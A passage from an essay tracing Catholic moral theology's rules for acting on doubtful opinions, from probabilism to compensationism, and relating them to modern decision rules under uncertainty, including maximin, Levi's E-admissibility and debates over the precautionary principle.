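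Between the two condemnations, Innocent XI dealt with a quarrel among the Jesuits. Thyrsus González, a Jesuit professor at Salamanca, had written a book in favour of probabiliorism, and in 1673 the head of the order refused to let him publish it. In 1680 the pope told González to defend the more probable opinion freely and to "manfully attack" the probabilists' view, and ordered the head of the Jesuits to let any member do the same. In one English translation, in *Sources of Catholic Dogma*, the pope tells González *not* to attack the probabilists vigorously, which can't be right, since the same decree lets other Jesuits attack them. The Jesuits elected González as their head in 1687, but his book did not appear until 1694.

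Opponents of probabilism later cited the decree of 1680 as a papal verdict against it. Probabilists replied, correctly, that the pope had only ordered freedom to teach. Innocent had condemned 65 propositions a year earlier and could have added probabilism to them if he had wanted to. But his praise for González leaves little doubt that he preferred the opponents' side.

Other Catholics moved in the same direction without a papal command. The Dominicans, Medina's own order, urged their members to adopt probabiliorism in 1656. The French clergy accepted it in 1700, and the Franciscans told their members to follow it in 1762.

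### Why neither extreme works

The merchant's loan shows what is wrong with laxism. He justified charging interest by the particular profit he had given up. The propositions that Innocent XI condemned include a much broader argument, that a lender may ask for more than he lent because everyone values ready money above future money. This argument applies to every loan. If a slight probability is enough, and this argument has at least a slight probability, then the ban on usury never binds anyone.

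The same thing would happen to most other rules, because clever people had written about thousands of cases and a slight argument for an exception is easy to find. A laxist can still call a rule binding when there is no argument at all against it, but there is some argument against most rules that people want to break.

The argument from ready money is respectable today, and Catholic theologians came to accept moderate interest, so an opinion can look lax and turn out to be correct. This does not justify laxism, because a laxist would have let the merchant act on the argument when it seemed weak, and also on hundreds of other weak arguments that never became stronger.

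Absolute tutiorism has the opposite fault. As Mausbach describes it, a mere conjecture that something is a duty binds the conscience as firmly as clear knowledge would. *Christian Moral Principles* explains that, since any expert's belief in an obligation is good reason to suppose one exists, people following this rule would either be paralysed by their doubts or suffocate under the restrictions that theologians proposed.

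Absolute tutiorism sometimes forbids every option. Suppose that the merchant's children are short of food and that he may have a duty to earn the extra 8 ducats for them. If he charges for the loan, he risks usury, and if he doesn't, he risks neglecting his family. A rule that forbids him to take either risk without certainty forbids both options, and he can't choose by asking which is safer, because both carry moral risk. He would need to ask which duty is more probable or more serious, and absolute tutiorism doesn't let him decide that way.

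Both extremes make the mistake of largely ignoring how strong the arguments are. A laxist lets a slight argument for liberty defeat a strong one for the law, and an absolute tutiorist does the reverse.

After Rome condemned tutiorism in 1690, probabilists could attack their rivals' arguments by saying that they led to it. Probabiliorists argued that people should follow the more probable opinion because it is more likely to keep them from material sin. Probabilists replied that the safer opinion does this even better, so the argument supports tutiorism instead. They made the same reply to equiprobabilists who said that people must try seriously to make their actions agree with objective morality.

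This reply works against someone who thinks that avoiding material sin is the only thing that matters, but a probabiliorist doesn't have to think so. He can say that avoiding wrongdoing is important but that a person also has other things to do with his life, and that requiring the more probable opinion is a reasonable balance between the two. Similarly, it is reasonable to drive at a moderate speed to reduce the risk of an accident, even though staying at home would reduce it further. But the probabiliorist then has to explain why the balance falls exactly where one opinion becomes more probable than the other.

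### Where the safer course remained compulsory

Even the probabilists made exceptions to their rule, and Harty's main example is the validity of the sacraments. A priest may not baptise a child with a liquid that is only probably water, or say Mass with doubtful wine. The first proposition that Innocent XI condemned in 1679 would have let priests follow a probable opinion about validity when a safer one was available.

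Harty allows exceptions for necessity and for cases where the Church certainly supplies whatever is missing. If a child is dying and the only liquid in the house may not count as water, the priest should use it, since a doubtful baptism is better than none. The Church can give a priest the authority he lacks to hear a confession, but it cannot make a baptism with another liquid valid.

Harty says that the safer course is also compulsory when a person certainly has a duty to achieve some end, such as eternal salvation. That person must use means that are certain to achieve it. Innocent XI had condemned the view that an unbeliever is excused for rejecting the faith on a less probable opinion.

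The same principle applies to a physician choosing a remedy. She has a duty to treat her patient, so if one drug is known to work and another is supported by only a few good authorities, she must give the first. She could not defend giving the second by saying that her opinion of it was solidly probable.

Medicine seldom offers certainty, though, and a physician who waited for a certain remedy would leave most of her patients untreated. In practice, the principle has to mean that she gives the best remedy she can find. She must therefore compare probabilities, which probabilists said ordinary people could not do. This is less of a problem for a physician, who is trained to compare remedies and can consult colleagues.

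A person must also take the safer course when someone else's established rights are at risk. A hunter who sees something moving in a thicket may have solid grounds for thinking it is a deer, but it might be a man. No law forbids him to shoot deer, so if solid probability were always enough, he could fire. But a man in the thicket would have a right to his life whatever the hunter thought, so the hunter must wait until he is sure. The restriction also protects litigants. Innocent XI condemned the view that a judge may decide a case on the less probable opinion, which would let him rule against the litigant with the better claim.

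The rule for doubtful debts is milder. Justice, as Harty puts it, demands equality between the parties. Suppose that the merchant once borrowed 100 ducats and can't remember whether he repaid them. If he pays 100 now and had already repaid the loan, he loses 100 ducats that were his. If he pays nothing and had not repaid it, the lender loses 100. The prevailing view was that he must pay at least *pro rata dubii*, in proportion to the doubt. So if there is a 40 per cent chance that he still owes the money, he must pay at least

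0.4 × 100 = 40 ducats.

This payment is certainly the wrong amount, since he owes either 100 ducats or nothing. It is fair only on average. Suppose ten people each borrowed 100 ducats from the same lender, four of them have not repaid him, and nobody knows which four. If each of the ten pays 40 ducats, the lender gets the 400 he is owed. But the six who had already repaid him lose 40 ducats each, and the four who had not each keep 60 that belong to him.

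A stricter theologian might ask for the whole 100 ducats, because the debt certainly existed and nothing has shown that it ended. A compromise is at least possible with money, but the hunter must either shoot or not.

### Liguori and the doubtful vow

Alphonsus Liguori, the most influential Catholic moral theologian of the eighteenth century, held three of the rules in turn. His teachers trained him as a probabiliorist. After years of hearing confessions, he decided probabiliorism was false and harmed people, and he defended probabilism in treatises of 1749 and 1755. Around 1762 he adopted equiprobabilism, and late in life he often said he was not a probabilist.

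Equiprobabilists treat doubt about whether a duty ever arose differently from doubt about whether it has ended, and a person can have either doubt about a vow.

Suppose a woman remembers praying about a pilgrimage, but the evidence is evenly balanced on whether she vowed to make it or only considered vowing. She does not have to go. Now suppose she certainly made the vow, but the evidence is evenly balanced on whether she has kept it. Perhaps she visited a shrine years ago and can't remember whether it was the one she promised to visit. In that case she must go.

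Liguori's followers defended this with a maxim from property law, *in dubio melior est conditio possidentis* ("in doubt, the possessor has the stronger position"). If two neighbours claim a field and their evidence is equally good, the one who already holds it keeps it. By the same reasoning, the woman was free before she made any vow, so she stays free if it is doubtful that she made one. Once she has certainly made a vow, she is bound by it, and a doubtful pilgrimage does not release her.

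Probabilists objected that liberty is *always* in possession, because nobody can have an obligation without first being free. On their view, the woman who certainly made a vow is free as long as she has solid grounds for thinking she kept it.

This objection is weak if we take the comparison with property seriously. The first owner of a field no longer possesses it once he has sold it. The woman was free before her vow, but she gave up some of that freedom by making it, and the question is whether she has got it back. The equiprobabilists seem to be using their own maxim correctly.

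It is less clear why the maxim should apply to conscience at all. In both versions of the case, the woman is as likely as not to have an obligation to make the pilgrimage, and breaking the vow would be equally serious. If what matters is the chance of doing wrong, both versions should have the same answer. An equiprobabilist might say that the certain vow is evidence that she still has an obligation. But if so, she should already have counted it when she judged the evidence evenly balanced, and he cannot count it again.

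He has a better argument from how promises work. Someone who makes a promise can keep track of whether she has kept it. If doubt alone released her, people would have a reason to be careless about remembering, and their promises would be worth less. There is no similar reason to make people keep a record of vows they never made. This argument supports treating the two cases differently without assuming that laws and liberties possess anything. Mausbach reports that many recent probabilists had stopped basing their system on the maxim, and he thinks it is easily misunderstood when applied to morality.

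The rest of Liguori's system depends on his claim that a person must follow the law when the opinion favouring it is clearly more probable. Mausbach illustrates the effect with the sale of curios. Liguori thought it probable that a seller may ask any price he likes for a curio, but more probable that he must keep to an expert's valuation. If an expert values an old coin at 50 ducats and a collector would pay 200, a probabilist dealer may ask for 200, but Liguori's later rule forbids this when the case for the expert's price is clearly and notably stronger.

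Liguori's reason was that we must look for the truth and, where we cannot find it, adopt the opinion that comes nearer to it. Mausbach objects that an obligation either exists or does not, so a more probable opinion that turns out to be false was never "near" the truth. He is right, but equiprobabilists can restate Liguori's point. A dealer who judges probabilities reasonably well will usually be right more often if he follows the more probable opinion whenever he is in doubt than if he follows the less probable one. That is a good reason to prefer the more probable opinion, but not a conclusive one, because a dealer who always took the safer opinion would break even fewer laws, and Liguori did not ask for that.

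Both schools claimed Rome's support. Probabilists argued that the Church could not have approved a false moral system, and that it had approved Liguori's works, including his treatises defending probabilism, in several official acts between 1803 and 1871. Equiprobabilists replied that the same acts covered his treatises defending equiprobabilism. Since the two systems contradict each other, the approval cannot show that either is true. Harty thought the practical difference between them was small, at least when the doubt was about whether a law existed. Moderate probabilists were already reluctant to call an opinion solidly probable if the case against it was much stronger.

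### Compensationism

In the nineteenth century a few theologians, among them Mannier, Laloux and Potton, proposed compensationism as a different kind of compromise.

They started from the accepted view of actions that have both a good and a bad effect. A surgeon may cause pain to save a leg, but not for a trivial reason. They said that acting on a less safe opinion also has a good effect, the benefit the action brings, and a bad effect, the danger of material sin. A person therefore needs a reason in proportion to that danger, which grows with the probability that the law binds and with the gravity of the law.

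The compensationists did not put this into numbers, but a modern reconstruction is simple. If *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *G* is how grave the wrong would be and *B* is the benefit of acting, then a person may act only if

*B* ≥ *p* × *G*.

If there is a 10 per cent chance of a wrong with a gravity of 100, the benefit must be at least 10. This has the form of an expected-value calculation. The examples below use invented figures.

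| Case | Probability of wrong | Gravity | Benefit required | Benefit available | May he act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat when it may be Friday, with bread on the table | 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Eating the same meat after a day without food | 50% | 4 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Shooting at what may be a man, to get a deer | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | No |

The rule is attractive partly because it explains the hunter's case. Probabilists had to list established rights as an exception to their system. A compensationist can say that killing a man is so grave that even a small chance of it outweighs the value of a deer. He can also explain the exception for necessity, since the benefit of a doubtful baptism is much greater when the child is dying.

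Probabilists objected that compensationism leads to tutiorism. If an action brings no benefit, *B* is zero, and the rule forbids the action whenever there is any chance that it is wrong. A person with nothing to gain would have to be certain that the action was lawful, as Sinnich had said.

The algebra is right, but the objection isn't very damaging. People rarely do things that bring no benefit, and someone who risks doing wrong for nothing seems to deserve criticism. When an action has some benefit, as most do, the rule permits it if the risk is small enough, whereas absolute tutiorism would still forbid it.

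A more serious problem is that the rule could collapse into tutiorism for grave matters. Many Christians thought that no earthly benefit could justify a mortal sin. If *G* is infinite for such sins, then *p* × *G* is infinite too, however small *p* is, and no finite benefit is enough. A compensationist can reply that the danger is only of *material* sin. Someone who breaks a law in good faith does not incur the guilt that made mortal sin seem infinitely bad, so the compensationist can treat *G* as finite. But he still has to say how large *G* is, and nobody had a scale for comparing a breach of God's law with an earthly benefit.

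Probabilists also replied that keeping one's liberty is always enough of a benefit when the law is uncertain. If that were true, the condition would always be met, and compensationism would become probabilism instead. But it is hard to believe that liberty is always worth so much. If it is worth 5 on the scale above, the man at supper may eat the meat even if he has bread, because the benefit required is only 2. But it does not justify taking a 10 per cent risk of a wrong with a gravity of 100, which requires a benefit of 10. A probabilist would have to show that the value of liberty rises with the gravity of the law, so that it is always great enough, and Harty reports no argument for this.

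The reconstructed rule can also be very lenient. It permits an action that is 90 per cent likely to be wrong, with a gravity of 100, if the benefit is 95. A probabilist would forbid the same action if the case for liberty was too weak to count as solidly probable. To forbid it too, a compensationist would have to add a minimum probability, as the older rules did.

Probabilists accepted part of compensationism as advice. A confessor could look for some further benefit before encouraging a penitent to act on a probable opinion, and if there was none, he could recommend the safer course without calling it a sin to refuse. In 1911 Harty reported that compensationism had won little support and was not yet a rival even to probabiliorism, which had largely disappeared. Most theologians by then were probabilists.

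## Worst-case rules and the precautionary principle, 1950 to the present

The compensationists weighed the benefit of acting against the probability and gravity of a possible wrong, but they had no scale for either. Around 1950, statisticians and economists used numbers to study similar choices, which involved harm and profit rather than sin. They often knew how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it was. Several proposed rules that focus on the worst possible outcome.

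Suppose a company has developed a technology that is either harmless or dangerous, and nobody can tell which. The company can release the technology or hold it back. If the technology is dangerous, it will do some damage even if the company holds it back, perhaps because somebody steals it. The invented figures below measure how good or bad each outcome is for everyone affected, not just the company.

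| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −1,000 |
| Hold | 0 | −50 |

### Five rules for the same choice

An option's *expected value* is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, as in Jill's choice of drugs. If *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is

10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*,

and the expected value of holding it is −50*p*. Releasing is better when 10 is greater than 960*p*, so *p* must be below 1/96, or about 1.04 per cent. A company that is 98 per cent sure the technology is harmless should therefore hold it back. Expected value is already a cautious rule when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

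The statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing is −1,000 and the worst outcome of holding is −50, so under this rule the company should hold. The company can apply the rule without knowing *p*, but learning *p* would not change the result. It should still hold under maximin even if the chance of danger were one in a billion and releasing a harmless technology were worth 10,000.

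Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed *minimax regret*. An option's regret is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome the company could have had in the same circumstances. If the technology is dangerous, the best available outcome is −50, so releasing it has a regret of 950. If it is harmless, holding it has a regret of 10. Under this rule, the company should choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, so it should hold the technology. Unlike maximin, the rule takes account of missed benefits. If releasing a harmless technology were worth 2,000, the largest regret of holding would be 2,000, and the company should release.

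The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought people should consider the best outcome as well as the worst. Under his rule, the chooser picks an optimism weight *a* between 0 and 1, gives that weight to each option's best outcome, and gives the remaining 1 − *a* to its worst. Releasing scores 10*a* − 1,000(1 − *a*), and holding scores −50(1 − *a*). Releasing scores higher only when *a* is above 95/96, or about 0.99.

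This is the same threshold as before, since 95/96 is 1 − 1/96. When there are only two states of the world and both options do better if the technology is harmless, the optimism weight works exactly like the probability that it is harmless. But a probability should depend on evidence about the technology, while an optimism weight reflects the chooser's attitude. The optimism of the company's directors seems a poor reason for the people at risk to accept a release.

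In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a *safety-first* rule, under which investors choose the option with the smallest chance of falling below some disaster level. If disaster means anything worse than −100, holding has no chance of it and releasing has a chance of *p*, so the rule favours holding unless *p* is zero. If disaster means anything worse than −20, both options have a chance of *p*, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose instead that the company considers only its own finances, that the figures in the table are its profits, and that it will go bankrupt unless it makes at least 5. Holding would then be certain to bankrupt it, while releasing would do so only with probability *p*, so the rule would favour releasing.

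| Rule | Release | Hold | Which to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 − 1,010*p* | −50*p* | Release if *p* is below 1/96 |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | −50 | Hold |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 950 | 10 | Hold |
| Hurwicz's rule | 1,010*a* − 1,000 | 50*a* − 50 | Release if *a* is above 95/96 |
| Safety-first (chance of worse than −100) | *p* | 0 | Hold if *p* is above 0 |

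The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, treats maximin, minimax regret and, in some settings, Hurwicz's rule as versions of the maxim "Live to fight another day". All three favour holding here, unless an extreme optimist is applying Hurwicz's rule. They do so for different reasons, and the cases with larger gains show that their agreement depends on the numbers.

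### Choosing when the evidence leaves a range

The company's experts will usually know something about *p* but be unable to settle on one figure. Suppose their evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

| Probability of danger | Expected value of releasing | Expected value of holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | −0.05 |
| 5% | −40.5 | −2.5 |

Both options are E-admissible because each is best on at least one estimate, releasing at the low end and holding at the high end.

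The philosopher Isaac Levi developed this idea in the 1970s, beginning with *On Indeterminate Probabilities*. He distinguished a person who has a definite probability but cannot say exactly what it is from one who has good reason not to settle on a probability. The first person might guess the middle of the range, but the second has no single figure to guess. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) held that the second person may use any estimate the evidence has not ruled out.

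Under Levi's two-step rule, a decision-maker first discards every option that is not E-admissible. If more than one option remains, the decision-maker may then choose the one with the best security level. Levi points out that "security level" is ambiguous. It can mean an option's worst possible outcome, which is −1,000 for releasing and −50 for holding. It can also mean an option's lowest expected value on any estimate in the range, which is −40.5 for releasing and −2.5 for holding. Levi uses the second meaning in his 1999 paper. The company should hold under either meaning.

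This two-step rule is the closest formal match to choosing the safer of two permissible actions. It also explains why anyone should have to prefer the safer action if both are permissible. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, says that a rational person must choose some E-admissible option, but that any particular one is "permitted" as far as expected utility is concerned. The second step applies a different standard, so releasing can be permissible by the first standard and still be ruled out by the second.

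Levi's approach closely resembles the treatment of doubt in moral theology, though he does not make the comparison himself. Medieval theologians told a person in doubt to choose by safety because he could not decide the matter from the reasons on each side. Levi's second step has the same role. When the only options are to release or hold, the company may release only if releasing is best on *every* estimate left open. This is similar to moderate tutiorism, which allowed the less safe opinion only when it was most probable.

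Levi uses "security" to mean safety from bad outcomes, while the theologians meant safety from sin. He also says explicitly that he does not require the second step, so people may use another criterion to choose among the E-admissible options, or none. A tutiorist therefore needs a further argument to make the second step a duty. He might say that the company may not gamble with other people's lives, just as the pharmacist may not sell bottles when one of them contains poison. This is a moral argument about who bears the risk, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

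Levi also denies that the second step is pessimistic. The company does not have to believe that the probability of danger is 5 per cent. But in this case it makes the same choice as a company that does believe it. Suppose the experts narrow the range to between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent. Releasing has the higher expected value at the middle of the new range, 0.8 per cent, but under the two-step rule the company must still hold because the top of the range is above 1.04 per cent.

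*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin) proposes measuring how much of the set of estimates favours each option. If we measure by length, releasing is best on about 19 per cent of the original range and about 67 per cent of the narrower one. These shares seem relevant, but how to use them isn't obvious, because the length of an interval isn't a probability. Treating it as one would bring back the single figure that the experts said they could not justify. The two-step rule avoids this problem but makes the highest estimate decisive, so a company that wants to release has a motive to dispute that estimate, and an opponent has a motive to raise it.

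### When the safest option is not permissible

The first step can exclude the safest option. Suppose the company could also destroy the technology and all its records, with a loss of 5 if the technology is harmless and 40 if it is dangerous. Maximin would favour destroying it, because the worst outcome would be −40, compared with −50 for holding. But destroying it has a higher expected value than holding only if the probability of danger is above one in three. No estimate in the experts' range is that high, so destroying the technology is not E-admissible.

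Maximin favors a more extreme precaution whenever its worst outcome is even slightly better, and people can nearly always find such a precaution. Levi's rule has the advantage that its first step excludes precautions that no reasonable estimate of the probabilities could justify.

Levi's own example has a stranger result. Someone who has no idea whether an event will happen can take one of two bets on it or decline both.

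| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +55 | −45 |
| Second bet | −45 | +55 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 |

Refusing both bets is the safest option because it cannot lose, but it isn't E-admissible. If the event has a 50 per cent chance, each bet has an expected value of 5, and at any other probability one of them is worth more. So whatever the probability, at least one bet is better than refusing, although the person doesn't know which.

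If the second bet is removed, refusing is the better choice when the event is unlikely, so both remaining options are E-admissible. Refusing has the better security level, so the first bet, which was acceptable when the second was available, becomes unacceptable. This violates a common requirement of rational choice, which Stewart calls property α, that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are removed.

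Levi accepts the violation, which he thinks we should expect when the evidence does not rank the options. That is a reasonable defence of the person making the choice, but it would worry a regulator, because someone who wanted to prevent a refusal could add another risky proposal that turns out well in the opposite circumstances. Refusing might then no longer be E-admissible.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin avoid the violation by omitting the first step and always choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. They would refuse both bets. The statistician Peter Walley allowed such cautious choices but did not require them. He noticed that someone who is offered the two bets separately and refuses each misses a certain gain of 10, because one bet pays 55 and the other loses 45 whatever happens.

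Levi answers that someone who expects both offers should consider them together, and that someone who doesn't expect the second has no reason to blame himself. This is right for a single person with two bets, but less reassuring for an institution that considers hundreds of proposals in separate meetings, because it could pass up a sure benefit by choosing the safer option each time.

### The precautionary principle

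Governments began to put a less exact form of caution into treaties in the 1980s. The best-known statement of it is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. The declaration provides that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

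This principle is weak because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action. A government applying it could reject the company directors' argument that they could release the technology because nobody had proved it dangerous. But the directors could still argue that the danger was very improbable or that holding the technology back was not cost-effective. In this respect the declaration resembles the theologians' view that the maxim "a doubtful law does not bind" does not protect anyone from poison.

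The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established how the activity causes harm. On this version, the threat itself is a reason to act, which goes further than saying that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. The statement still doesn't specify how probable the threat must be or which measures are enough.

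The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem notes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that people have used the principle as a decision rule for selecting an option, as a general requirement on how officials make decisions, and as a rule about what to believe. Most of the dispute among decision theorists concerns its use as a decision rule.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle precise by limiting where it applies. He started from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice and had listed the conditions that make it reasonable. Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle tells people to use maximin when:

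1. they have no reliable information about the probabilities, or good reason to discount what they have;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures;
3. the other options have unacceptable outcomes; and
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic possibilities and not mere fantasies.

The release-or-hold case meets the third condition if −1,000 is unacceptable and −50 is tolerable. It meets the fourth if there is a plausible account of how the technology could do such damage. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because a range from 0.1 to 5 per cent is much better than complete ignorance. Whether it meets the second depends on the gain. People might not care much about a more convenient telephone, but they would care about a treatment for a fatal disease, and patients who die waiting for it have not received an acceptable minimum.

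Gardiner's second condition makes maximin much more plausible, but it also means that maximin changes fewer decisions. Suppose people care so little about the gain that releasing a harmless technology is worth 0.1 instead of 10. Releasing then has the higher expected value only if the probability of danger is below about one in 9,500. The experts' whole range is above that, so holding has the higher expected value on every estimate, and no special rule of caution is needed. Maximin changes the decision only if the evidence cannot exclude probabilities that low, which is roughly the situation Gardiner's first condition describes.

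*There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses practices from navigation to argue that precautions are too varied to rank from weak to strong. This counts against treating Gardiner's principle as the core of everything people call precaution. But a navigator could accept the argument and still use maximin in cases that meet Gardiner's four conditions.

Under Gardiner's first condition, the reason for caution is that we don't know the probabilities. In *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes this reason from risk-avoidance, which means giving more attention to worse outcomes even when one knows the probabilities. According to Stewart, Buchak considers risk-avoidance the better foundation for precaution.

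The distinction matters when new evidence arrives, because evidence can remove caution based on an uncertain probability but not caution based on aversion to risk. Suppose further research shows that the probability of danger is exactly 0.8 per cent. Someone who was cautious only because the probability was uncertain should now release, since 0.8 per cent is below the threshold. Someone who avoids risk by doubling the probability of the dangerous outcome in the calculation should still hold, because his threshold is 1/192, or about 0.52 per cent.

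### The objection that caution forbids everything

In *Precautions & Nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms because there are risks on every side. Banning a pesticide may reduce harvests, and refusing to approve a drug may leave people ill. If the principle forbids any step that creates a risk of harm, it forbids the precaution along with the activity, and people who try to follow it can do nothing.

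For example, in the release-or-hold table, both releasing and holding might do harm, so a rule against risking any harm would forbid both. Absolute tutiorism had the same fault in the case of the merchant whose children were short of food.

Sunstein's argument refutes any principle that applies to a mere possibility of harm and never compares harms. It doesn't refute maximin, which compares the worst outcomes and always selects at least one option, or Gardiner's principle, which applies only when the cautious option has an acceptable minimum.

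A more limited principle can still run into the problem. Suppose the company's technology might also prevent a catastrophe worth −1,000, so that both options have the same worst outcome. Maximin then gives no guidance, even if one catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than the other. A sensible person would compare the probabilities. One can always invent some way for a precaution to end in disaster, and Gardiner's fourth condition helps by ruling out such far-fetched catastrophes, but it doesn't help when both catastrophes are realistic.

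The paralysis argument assumes that every option carries the kind of harm that triggers the principle, and that the principle provides no way to rank those harms. Defenders of precaution can deny the second assumption, but then they have to explain how the harms should be ranked.

### Peterson's theorems

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued, for a different reason, that the precautionary principle was incoherent as a decision rule. He proved that several minimal versions of it each conflict with other requirements of rational choice. His framework requires only judgements about which outcomes are more likely or more desirable, without numbers.

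The first version requires an agent to reject an option that is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and to treat two options as equally good if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Peterson combined this with the requirement that, other things being equal, a lower probability of a bad outcome is better.

Suppose two reactors each have a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident. The first has a 1.5 per cent chance of an accident that kills a thousand people and a 0.5 per cent chance of one that kills a million. For the second, these probabilities are reversed. On Peterson's first version, the reactors are equally good because catastrophe is equally likely with either. But the first is plainly better because it is less likely to have the worse accident.

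Stewart proves that this contradiction does not depend on Peterson's further assumption that people can rank all their options. It does require two catastrophes of unequal badness, and the part of the principle that treats options with equal chances of catastrophe as tied. That part is easy to dispute, because people who worry about catastrophes can also care how bad they are. Stewart himself suggests that a supporter of precaution might reject it.

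Peterson's second theorem is more serious because it targets a much weaker version of the principle. This version requires people to reject an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely to end in catastrophe, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. Peterson showed that it conflicts with three other requirements taken together. The first two are that people can rank all their options consistently and that they never prefer an option that does no better than its rival whatever happens. The third, which he called the Archimedean condition, is that a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can compensate for some non-negligible change in the chance of catastrophe.

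The conflict is easiest to see with two ways of releasing the company's technology.

| | Chance of +10 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −1,000 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 5% | 94% | 1% | −9.5 |
| Wide release | 98% | 0.5% | 1.5% | −5.2 |

If half a percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", the principle rules out the wide release. Someone willing to accept a slightly greater chance of catastrophe for a much better chance of an ordinary benefit will find the release acceptable, so no one can consistently follow the principle and accept that trade-off.

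### Boyer-Kassem's answer and Stewart's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but disputes its assumptions. The theorem applies only when someone can list the possible outcomes of each option, and Boyer-Kassem objects that people often invoke precaution when they cannot do this. Manufacturers who began using chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not foresee the damage to the ozone layer.

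Stewart replies that the list can be vague and provisional, but that no principle can guide a choice without some idea of what might happen. He is right about decision rules, including maximin and Levi's two-step rule, neither of which can protect anyone from an outcome missing from the table. But this limitation is a reason to want something besides a decision rule, such as a requirement to look for unexpected effects.

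Boyer-Kassem also rejects the Archimedean condition. He argues that the point of calling some outcomes catastrophic is that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. Anyone who accepts the precautionary principle already denies that such trades are possible, so the principle is bound to contradict a condition that allows them. He adds that money in one place and deaths in another may have no common measure.

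His remaining objection is that Peterson's principle takes account of only the most likely catastrophe for each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it, either of which might kill the repair team. To put figures on his case, suppose that the first method kills the team in six different circumstances, each with a probability of about 7.5 per cent, and the second kills them in one circumstance with a probability of 15 per cent. The first method is three times as likely to kill the team, at 45 per cent. But under Peterson's principle we compare 7.5 per cent with 15 per cent and choose the first. If we describe the six circumstances as one, we compare 45 per cent with 15 per cent and choose the second.

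This counterexample is convincing because a choice between life and death should not depend on how finely we describe the circumstances. But it does not work against Stewart's version, which adds up all the circumstances in which an option leads to its catastrophic outcome.

Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could deal with each objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017) was not persuaded, and responded in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. They disagreed in part about whether Peterson could extend his theorem to options with no common measure of value. Peterson suggested that if two such options are incomparable and one is permissible, so is the other. Boyer-Kassem doubted that this rule would be enough.

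Stewart shows why Peterson's rule is doubtful. Suppose three options can reasonably be ranked either A, B, C or C, B, A. A and B are incomparable because the rankings disagree about them, and A is permissible because it comes first on one ranking. But B comes first on neither, so it is odd to say that B must be permissible too.

He proves the extension without that rule in his second theorem, which needs only two assumptions besides the basic one that every choice has at least one acceptable option. The first is the weak precautionary principle, restricted to options with a single catastrophic outcome. The second is that in at least one pair of options like the two releases, the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The theorem holds whether or not people can compare catastrophes with ordinary benefits in general, and whether or not the two options are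 exactly equally good.

This is a strong reply to the claim that incommensurability rescues the principle. But the theorem is nearly true by definition, because its assumptions that people must always reject a certain kind of option and that they may sometimes accept one are plainly inconsistent. The theorem does not show which assumption to give up, and a person who never accepts such an option does not contradict herself, so "incoherent" is too strong a word. Boyer-Kassem similarly says that Peterson has really argued that the principle is inconsistent with other conditions.

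The second assumption is nevertheless hard to deny. If the better outcome were the end of a common fatal disease, most people would accept some non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe to make that outcome much more likely. A defender of the principle can agree by making "sufficiently more likely" depend on the possible gain. Stewart suggests that an increase in the chance of catastrophe could count as sufficient only if it leaves the riskier option with a lower minimum expected value. With the exact probabilities in the table, the wide release has the higher expected value, so the principle would no longer forbid it. But the principle would then include the kind of trade-off that many of its supporters wanted to avoid.

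### Whether caution comes first or second

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. People would first discard the options that are not E-admissible and then choose the one with the highest minimum expected value. This is Levi's rule with the second step made compulsory. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have proposed models that reverse this order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value among the remaining options.

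If the company's experts think the probability of danger may be as high as 5 per cent, the company should hold under either order. But suppose they become sure that the probability is at most one in a million. Releasing is then the only E-admissible option, so under Levi's rule the company must release. If the company has to avoid catastrophe first, and −1,000 counts as a catastrophe while −50 does not, it must still hold. To release, it would need a further rule that a chance of one in a million is small enough to ignore.

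If avoiding catastrophe comes first, a small change in the boundary between catastrophic and merely bad outcomes, or between negligible and non-negligible probabilities, can therefore reverse the choice. Levi's order has a similar weakness, since the choice can change when the highest estimate crosses 1.04 per cent. But near that point the two options have almost the same expected value on the highest estimate, so on that estimate a mistake about where the boundary lies loses little expected value. Putting catastrophe first gives no such assurance, because outcomes of −499 and −501 can fall on opposite sides of the line even though they are almost equally bad.

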